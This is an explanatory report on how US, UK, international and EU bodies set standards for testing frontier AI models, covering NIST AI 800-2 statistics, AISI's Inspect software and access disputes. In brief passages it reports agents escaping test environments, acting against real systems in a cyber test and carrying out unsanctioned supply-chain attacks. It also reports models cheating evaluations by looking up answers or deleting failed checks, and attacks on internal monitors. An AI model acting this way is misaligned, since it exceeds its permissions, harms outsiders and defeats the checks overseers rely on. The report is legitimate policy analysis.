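The centre is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been serving as acting director.

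### What AI 800-2 covers

The centre's most detailed guidance on testing is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST published as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It covers benchmarks that, like AILuminate, use software to score the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is mainly for technical staff who run such tests, but NIST hopes that buyers will also use it to interpret the results. The practices draw on the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers.

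The draft has three parts, in the order of the work. Evaluators first define what they want to find out (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks that measure it (Practice 1.2). For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to explain mortgages learns little from the chatbot's score in competition mathematics. If the stakes are high, evaluators may need to look at a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. NIST lists this as an emerging practice.

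The second part covers running the test. Evaluators choose settings such as the wording of the prompts and the number of attempts, guided by four principles: comparability, external validity (whether the result would hold outside the test), cost control and getting the model to perform well. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simple, but a model that needs a different prompt to do its best will look weaker than it is. Evaluators then track their results and look for bugs, such as an answer key that accepts "1000" but rejects "1,000".

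In the third part, evaluators analyse the statistical uncertainty, share the details of the test and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. NIST encourages them to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. It lists releasing full transcripts as another emerging practice.

AI 800-2 covers testing in much more detail than ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a company to test its systems but does not specify how. It is less specific than AILuminate, because it covers how to run a benchmark and report the score, but not which benchmark to use or what score is good enough. Two competent teams could follow it and get different results for the same model, though a reader could find out why if the teams also followed the reporting practices.

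### How many times to ask each question

The settings in Practice 2.1 include the number of trials per test item, which is how many times the evaluator asks the model the same question. This matters because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model always gets the same 80 right and has an even chance on each of the other 120. Its true accuracy is 70 per cent, but a single run might easily give 67 or 73 per cent.

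How large the uncertainty is depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the companion document AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on these particular questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of similar questions. With *n* questions and *k* trials of each, the standard errors are:

benchmark accuracy: √(W ÷ nk)

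generalized accuracy: √(B ÷ n + W ÷ nk)

W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and B is the variance in success rates across questions. In this example, W is 0.15 and B is 0.06.

| Trials per question | Answers to score | Standard error, these 200 questions | Standard error, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
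| 10 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

Repeating the questions soon stops helping an evaluator who wants to make the broader claim. The error in the last column can't fall below 1.7 points, however many trials there are, because the 200 questions might be unusually easy or hard. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would produce as many answers as asking the 200 questions five times, and would bring the error down to 1.4 points, if the evaluator had enough good questions.

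Under the reporting practices, an evaluator who ran five trials could say that the model scored 70 per cent on this benchmark, give or take 2.4 points (a 95 per cent confidence interval), and would state the number of trials. An evaluator who claimed that the model gets 70 per cent of such questions right would need a margin of more than four points. When NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

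NIST also tried a more complex statistical method, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. This often gave narrower margins of error, though it requires more assumptions. It also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

### The Princeton researchers' objection

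In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University also argue that repeated trials matter because accuracy doesn't show whether a system is reliable. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, and they object that NIST treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Suppose a company tests two models on 200 customer-service tasks and both score 70 per cent. The first always fails the same 60 tasks, so the company can send those to a human. The second has a 70 per cent chance of completing each task, so the company can't predict which customers it will fail. A single run doesn't show this difference. After five runs, the first model will have completed the same 140 tasks every time, while the second will have completed only about 34 of the tasks every time.

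The comment draws on a study by Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues, who tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, how well a model predicts its own failures, and how much harm those failures do. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled a broken connection well but failed when a request was worded differently.

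Some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests themselves. Agents looked overconfident on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, partly because its answer key contained errors. When the researchers removed the known errors, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. The researchers call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. But the argument for repeated runs applies to any system that can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

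Cost is the best reason to keep the extra runs optional. Running each task five times in each of three wordings turns 200 attempts into 3,000, and an agent's attempt at a long software task costs far more than an answer to a multiple-choice question. A sensible compromise would be to expect repeated runs when a system will act without supervision and leave them optional when a person will check its work. The Princeton researchers make a similar distinction, noting that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to replace them.

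For dangerous capabilities, the same data should be interpreted the opposite way. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack in only one of five attempts is unreliable, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who ran the test once would probably see a failure and might report that the model lacked the capability.

Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and NIST listed no final version in its AI news in early December. When CAISI released the draft, it said it didn't plan to publish the feedback. Unlike an ISO committee, NIST can leave out the Princeton proposals without explaining why. Readers can compare the final text only with the few comments that commenters published themselves.

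### The rest of the series

AI 800-2 is one of several NIST documents on testing and managing advanced AI. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Document | Subject | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second public draft, January 2025 | Comments closed 15 March 2025; no final version |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | Initial public draft, 30 January 2026 | Comments closed 31 March; no final version |
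| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark results | Report, 19 February 2026 | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Report, early 2026 | Published |
| AI 200-2 | Designing customised tests | Initial public draft, 7 August 2026 | Comments closed 6 October; no final version |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much a model helps its users | Initial public draft, 24 November 2026 | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

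AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 are technical reports in the general sense, not the ISO/IEC sense. AI 800-3 argues for a statistical method, and AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe current practices and difficulties.

AI 800-1 is NIST's closest equivalent to the Frontier Model Forum's reports. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes it as best practices for developers who want to manage the risk of deliberate misuse. It is still a draft more than 20 months after comments closed. NIST has no deadline like the one that makes ISO cancel a stalled project.

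NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of using a shared benchmark. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts a system through a set of "events" that produce data on the qualities it cares about. This should suit a hospital with needs that no public benchmark covers. It won't help a buyer compare two suppliers unless both agree to take part in the same events.

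The last document in the table, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, has an SP 2400 number instead of an AI 800 one because NIST has adopted the new federal vocabulary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using a model, which the Frontier Model Forum's simulated attacks are also meant to measure. A draft on adversarial machine learning, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, also has an SP 2400 number, so a search for only the AI 800 series will miss both documents.

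### From a zero draft to a formal standard

None of these documents automatically becomes a formal standard. NIST has a separate project for that purpose, called Zero Drafts, in which it writes a first text, gathers comments and hands the result to a standards body. The early work is done in public before a committee starts, so an engineer at a small company who has no time to follow an ISO project can still email comments to NIST.

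The TEVV draft has the most direct bearing on frontier models. NIST began with an outline, and the Frontier Model Forum sent comments on 12 September 2025. The Forum agreed with NIST that developers often can't formally verify large models (prove mathematically that they behave as intended) and that tests of them usually yield probabilities. But it thought the outline missed a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. A system that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, by contrast, has one kind of input and a narrow range of outputs, so testers know what to check.

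The Forum therefore asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, based on practices like those in its own reports. It wanted NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of the finished system, which may have filters and other safeguards. It also asked NIST to clarify whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, since a test that helps engineers improve a product may be unsuitable for deciding whether the product meets a standard. These are useful corrections. For example, an auditor who tested a model through a filtered chatbot could easily mistake the filter's effects for the model's own behaviour.

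The Forum also recommended that evaluators should often measure "marginal risk", a comparison with existing tools. This request deserves more scepticism, because in its own report on thresholds three months earlier, the Forum had blamed that comparison for "risk creep". The Forum's comments don't propose a fixed baseline to prevent this.

The Forum wanted NIST to contribute the draft to SC 42, so that it would extend existing ISO/IEC standards instead of competing with them. ANSI could propose the draft there as an ordinary project, as it could with the INCITS text. A good first draft would save the working group some months of writing, though it wouldn't shorten the consultations and ballots.

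The TEVV draft seems to be a long way from that point. NIST's recent AI news lists neither a full draft nor a transfer to a standards body, so NIST may not have moved past the outline, 15 months after the Forum commented. AI 200-2 partly overlaps with the draft and asks for views on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST could reuse the answers in the Zero Draft, although its announcement doesn't connect the two.

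### Access to unreleased models

The centre has access to models before deployment, which most organisations that write guidance lack. It tested a model before release jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, when both were still called safety institutes. In May 2026 it made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are voluntary, so the centre's access depends on the companies' continued goodwill.

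The public sees little of what the centre learns this way. The models named in its recent news, as listed by NIST, are mostly Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Their developers have published the weights, so the centre needed no agreement to test them. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News. The centre has published guidance since then, including the uplift draft.

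The centre's independence has also come into question. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to. ABC News later reported that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the government could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it easier to tell if the centre published its results.

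The centre could also gain influence through procurement. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI for a government platform called USAi. If the government required suppliers to report results as AI 800-2 describes, developers would have a commercial reason to follow it, even if it were still a draft.

### The White House testing framework

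A separate scheme tests the cyber capabilities of frontier models before their release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the scheme on 2 June and that officials finished it by the August deadline. CAISI has a role, but national security agencies hold most of the authority, according to the public description.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Officials build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to that model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency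 (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit.

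The order gives the government time with a model, but nothing disclosed so far gives it a veto over release. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, goes further than the public evidence when he describes the framework as secret regulation that determines which models companies can release. Still, a company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill on export rules, may not feel entirely free to refuse its requests.

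### Why it matters that the method is secret

It makes sense to keep part of a cyber test secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA would interest other governments. MLCommons hides its official prompts for a similar reason but publishes its hazard categories and grading rules. The White House has withheld that kind of information as well as the tasks.

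This makes errors harder to find. For example, a secret benchmark might have 50 hacking tasks and a threshold of 70 per cent. Suppose a faulty software update makes ten of the tasks impossible and nobody notices. A model that can do 80 per cent of the working tasks then completes 32 of the 50, scores 64 per cent and avoids the extra scrutiny. Under AI 800-2, evaluators would look for such bugs, report results for each task and perhaps release transcripts, any of which might expose the mistake. If the NSA's own staff miss it, there may be nobody else who can point it out.

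The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and existing contracts with the agencies involved, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The outside checks would add time and expense, but they would address much of the problem of undetected errors without revealing the tasks.

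They wouldn't produce a standard that anyone else could use. An auditor can't certify a company against a threshold the auditor isn't allowed to read, and a hospital can't write that threshold into a contract. The experts drafting INCITS 594202x can't compare the government's method with their draft. Even a developer that has taken part may be unable to tell the committee what it learned, although its engineers will remember the experience when they argue for or against a clause.

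The framework could still influence practice more than any published document. A developer whose launch may depend on the government's test has a strong incentive to prepare for it, and may design its internal tests around whatever officials reveal. Competitors and foreign standards bodies would then have to guess at the reasons for the developer's choices. Officials could avoid some of this by publishing how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how they chose the threshold, while keeping the tasks classified. The uplift draft, which is open for public comment until 22 February, would be a natural place for general advice of this kind.

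## The UK AI Security Institute and the international network of institutes

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is much larger. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. AISI doesn't write formal standards, and companies are free to ignore its advice. It influences developers by testing their models before release and telling them what it found, and other testers by giving away its software.

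### Testing models and reporting back

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated testing, which takes a few days to run, or up to two weeks with checks and a report. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two adapting the tests to the model by hand, devising new attacks on its safeguards and asking experts to probe it. If they find a big jump in ability, they can spend several weeks on more intensive work, including trials of how much the model helps people with a task. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and acknowledged that it was hard to test rigorously in the short time before a release.

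AISI passes its findings to developers, who can then, for example, block an attack that got past their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported voluntary work of this kind on 6 October 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says such work has strengthened safeguards and helped companies weigh risks when they release models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Most of this evidence comes from the government or from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, and it doesn't show how often a finding delayed or changed a release.

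AISI also publishes some results that developers might prefer not to make public. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

None of this amounts to certification. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for outside tests to show with confidence that a system was safe. It hoped to define in advance which results would cross a dangerous threshold, and thought governments should help set the thresholds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first being the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. A developer can therefore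 release a model even after receiving an alarming report from AISI.

### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

Testing an AI model requires software that gives the model tasks and tools, scores its answers and keeps a record. AISI released its software for this, Inspect, as open source in spring 2024, so anyone can use, check or change the code.

To test whether a model can break into a badly configured server, for example, an evaluator writes the task, chooses the tools the model may use and sets a scoring rule, such as whether the model finds a "flag" hidden on the server. Inspect runs the model through the task inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep it from affecting other computers, and logs what it does. Another team can run the same test on a different model and compare the logs as well as the scores. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made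 tests on subjects from coding to behaviour.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code, according to AISI. The evaluation firm Apollo Research abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, the non-profit that surveyed the developers' safety frameworks, built its cloud testing platform on top of Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several national institutes, including the American one, use it too. This is strong evidence of use, because these teams have rebuilt their daily work around the software and would find it hard to stop using it.

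Inspect is starting to work like a standard, although nobody voted to make it one. Laboratories that use it produce the same kind of log without discussing it. If a written standard only required them to record every step of a test, each might do so in its own way, and another laboratory would struggle to compare the records. Laboratories that use Inspect can still choose different tests, put different amounts of effort into getting the best out of a model, and disagree about which scores are worrying.

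Shared code also spreads mistakes. If Inspect had a bug that marked some correct answers wrong, AISI, METR and Apollo could all underestimate the same model, and their matching results would look like independent confirmation. Because Inspect has so many contributors, somebody would probably notice the bug sooner than if each team used its own private software. A sensible evaluator would still repeat the most important tests with different tools.

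On 18 June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything else a testing organisation needs. Of its five layers, "Evaluate" covers the tests themselves and "Isolate" covers how to contain them, with stricter containment for riskier work. "Connect" covers the link between researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that the organisation can control its costs and audit what its staff send. "Run" covers researchers' machines, data and computing power, and "Scale" covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. AISI suggests that organisations could use the Playbook for "building their own AISI", which could save a new national institute a lot of time. AISI calls the Playbook a snapshot and says it will keep updating it.

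AISI soon had to improve its own containment. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs they used that access on real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. The incident was embarrassing for an institute that offers its set-up as a model for others, but AISI made the main fixes in about two months and published them.

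### The statement of 12 October 2026

Inspect and the Playbook are for people who test models. In October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) for developers. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI expects to play a key part in that work.

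AISI's main concern is that AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risks and oversee their systems. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Most guidance from MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum focuses on the finished model or the decision to release it, which is too late if an agent has already escaped from a test environment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that agents have escaped from test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards.

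AISI wants to work with developers and others on the practices and controls it considers most urgent. It hopes the resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards", so this work is a clear case of pre-standardisation. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

That disclaimer should make developers more willing to take part, and it is accurate, since AISI has no power to impose requirements. The drawback is that developers can decline any practice they find too expensive, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum can keep an unwelcome threshold out of its reports. Unlike those members, though, AISI doesn't sell models. It can also check whether a practice works. In July, for instance, AISI described how its staff had attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. A standards committee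 would benefit from hearing both from the company that built a safeguard and from someone who has tried to get past it.

### Access by consent

AISI can do this kind of testing only if companies agree, because it has no legal power to make them share a model. In September 2026, its access was at risk. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

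The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration. AISI published its statement on best practice the next day.

The interruption lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, which was long enough for a company to release a model that AISI had never seen. Without early access, AISI could still have tested models once they were on sale, but it would have lost the chance to warn a developer about a flaw before release. It can test open-weight models at any time. In one comparison, AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

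Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should develop other strengths. They want it to support British firms that test AI, with Inspect as the industry's common tool, and to help define what the government needs from firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. UKAS, which accredits certification bodies in Britain, could then certify the firms that meet those requirements. They also suggest that AISI lead research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents.

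This is a sensible precaution, and AISI could do much of it without the US government's permission. But other evaluators value AISI's tools and advice partly because its staff use them on the newest models. If AISI had no early access for several years, its advice on frontier models would probably become less useful, although Inspect could still be good software.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would rather deal with the cause. On 18 November, the day after Cavanaugh and Camilleri's article appeared, it listed the lack of statutory powers of access among the ten gaps it identified. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

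One objection to giving AISI legal powers is that developers may become less frank with it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that AISI would risk its status as a trusted, independent technical body if it became a regulator. Parliament could avoid this by giving another authority the power to demand access and leaving AISI to run the tests.

Such a law would be harder to enforce against foreign companies. As the committee acknowledges, most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. But if the White House repeated its September request, an American developer would have to disobey one of the two governments or delay entering the British market, and many would probably choose to delay.

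An evaluator with access may still be unable to publish what it learned. For example, a developer might let an outside evaluator study internal data on how much AI is speeding up the developer's research, then redact the most informative evidence from the report because it could help competitors speed up too.

The developer might be right about that danger, but readers would have to take much of the evaluator's reasoning on trust. The developer would control both whether the evaluator saw the data and what it could publish. A committee that wanted to standardise such assessments would know the evaluator's conclusion but couldn't fully check it.

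Senior figures in the British government are already concerned about AI's role in speeding up AI research. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript from the committee's chair, records the prime minister reading MPs part of a letter from AISI on 30 November. In it, AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". AISI can get a warning to the prime minister within a day, which no standards committee could do. But neither AISI nor the prime minister can make a company share its model unless Parliament passes a law.

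### The international network

AISI also coordinates a group of similar bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. By then the British and American members had dropped "safety" from their names.

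The members don't all want the same things from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and will keep advocating for US interests. Other countries, including Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, have founded their own institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. CEPA worries that companies could face conflicting tests if every government develops its own standards. The network can reduce this problem among its members, but they don't include China, which produces many of the best open-weight models.

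The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes started with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network presented the test as a way to compare methods, not to discover anything new about the model.

In San Diego they moved on to what good testing requires. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published on 12 February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. They should match the test to its purpose, report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one may fail in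 another.

Few people would disagree with these points, which is partly why ten members could agree on them so quickly. Members and industry representatives hadn't settled how flexible a report template should be, how much evaluators should disclose, what they should do first when resources are limited, or how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

Several members later published their own answers to these questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions and oversight. The Canadian institute favours maximum transparency about aims and methods, but would withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons or successful ways around safeguards. The French institute advises evaluators to identify, before choosing a test, which decision their work will inform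 and which results would change it. It also recommends starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something, much as AISI does with its tiers.

### What the first guidance recommends

The network finished its first best practice document in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced it on 23 July. The document is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they didn't build. It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guidance on benchmarks, and goes further on some points, including capability elicitation (adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can really do).

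NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep the questions they use for these adjustments separate from those they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for trying out prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, which evaluators shouldn't look at until they finish adjusting. NAAIMES considers failing to separate the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

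The hypothetical model from the discussion of AI 800-2 illustrates the mistake. It has a true accuracy of 70 per cent on 200 questions, with a standard error of 2.7 points for a single run. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on all 200 questions, and none of the prompts is really better than the others. The best of the 20 runs will typically score about 75 per cent by luck alone. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by about five points. If the evaluator tests the winning prompt on fresh questions, the expected score is 70 per cent again.

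Separating the questions leaves fewer for the final score. If an evaluator uses four of the 200 questions for the first look and 150 for adjustments, 46 remain. Asking each of those five times gives a standard error for similar questions of 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for all 200. An evaluator who made the adjustments with 50 questions and kept 146 for the end would get 2.5 points. NAAIMES allows for this by calling its percentages a rule of thumb and noting that the number of questions in each set matters more than the set's share of the total.

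NAAIMES also recommends that when one AI model grades another's answers, as in AILuminate, evaluators have people grade a representative sample too. It mentions a statistical method, prediction-powered inference, that can make the results more reliable. In its simplest form, the method measures the AI judge's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the overall score. For example, suppose an AI judge passes 70 per cent of 1,000 answers. Experts also grade 100 of them and pass 63, where the judge passed 71. The judge's pass rate on the sample was eight points too high, so the corrected score is 62 per cent. Because the sample is small, the correction is uncertain by a few points, but this is less than the eight-point error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

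NAAIMES also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and the AI judge's decisions, and to record the model version, the provider and the exact code they used. Two providers can offer the same model at different levels of quality, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power. Logs can also expose cheating that a total score hides, such as a model searching for the answers online or deleting a check that it had failed. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

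These instructions are specific enough for another evaluator to check whether a team followed them. But NAAIMES left out how to build a new test, how to interpret the results, attacks on safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps its users. An evaluator could follow the guidance perfectly and still be unable to say whether a model is too dangerous to release. In 2024, AISI had already cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

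### How the timing compares with ISO

The network finished its document less than eight months after the San Diego meeting. ISO's default consultation and voting periods alone add up to more than that. At ISO's usual pace of 18 to 36 months, a standard on the same subject proposed at that meeting would appear between June 2027 and December 2028.

This comparison slightly overstates the network's speed. Its members had been working together since November 2024, and counting from then, their first guidance took 20 months, which is within ISO's usual range. They also had an American draft to build on, and they chose a subject on which they already largely agreed. They only had to satisfy one another, while an ISO committee would have had to respond to every comment from national bodies.

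The network's document also has no obvious ISO equivalent. Like an ISO/IEC Technical Report, it sets no requirements, but it often says what evaluators "should" do, and a Technical Report can't contain recommendations. SC 42 could use the material in ISO/IEC 42119-8, its planned document on benchmarks and tests of generative AI. The institutes couldn't vote on the result, but their staff could join the working group as experts.

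So far there is little evidence that evaluators outside the network have adopted its guidance. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises it for Australian readers, but Australia is a member and helped to write the guidance. Evaluators who use Inspect will find some of the advice easy to follow because the software already keeps detailed logs. NAAIMES recommends Inspect along with Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The members plan to focus on agents next. They will probably find it harder to agree on how to evaluate these, because an agent's result depends on its tools, time limit and computing limit as well as on the model. AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes both an agent's score and how fast frontier capabilities appear to be improving.

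## European harmonised standards and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Like the international network's guidance for evaluators, European harmonised standards are voluntary. But a company has a strong reason to follow them, because doing so shifts the burden of proof if a regulator challenges it. The relevant standards support the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

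JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has worked on AI standards since 2021. Its first standard for the Act wasn't ready until July 2026, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the others were still unfinished. Meanwhile, independent experts took just over nine months to write a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.

### How a standard acquires legal force

The Act describes in fairly general terms what a high-risk system must achieve. For example, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must make sure that the system keeps logs and is suitably accurate. The provider can choose its own way of doing this, but then has to persuade the authorities that its solution is good enough. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the system meets whichever requirements the standard covers, which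 lawyers call the presumption of conformity. The authorities can still act against the provider but, as the European Commission explains, they have to disprove conformity.

A standard goes through several stages before it has this effect. The Commission first issues a formal request listing the legal requirements that the standards must cover. For high-risk AI, it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Experts appointed by national standards bodies then write the drafts in JTC 21. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors" and advise on the law, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

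The finished draft goes to enquiry, during which anyone can comment through a national standards body and the national members of CEN and CENELEC vote. JTC 21 then revises the text, and the members normally hold a second, formal vote. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, their members in 34 countries must make it a national standard without changing it. Britain is one of the 34, although it has left the EU.

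At this point the standard has no more legal force than ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission (2026) described how it then assesses the standard in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Officials check, among other things, that the requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that others could reproduce the tests. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the presumption begins. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which part of the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

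Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and it follows a cited standard on logging. If a regulator thinks the logs are inadequate, the regulator must show how they fall short of the Act. But the presumption of conformity wouldn't help the company against a claim that its rankings discriminate, because a logging standard doesn't cover discrimination.

EN 18286, on quality management, is so far the only standard to have completed this route for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the dates of its adoption and citation.

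| Stage | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
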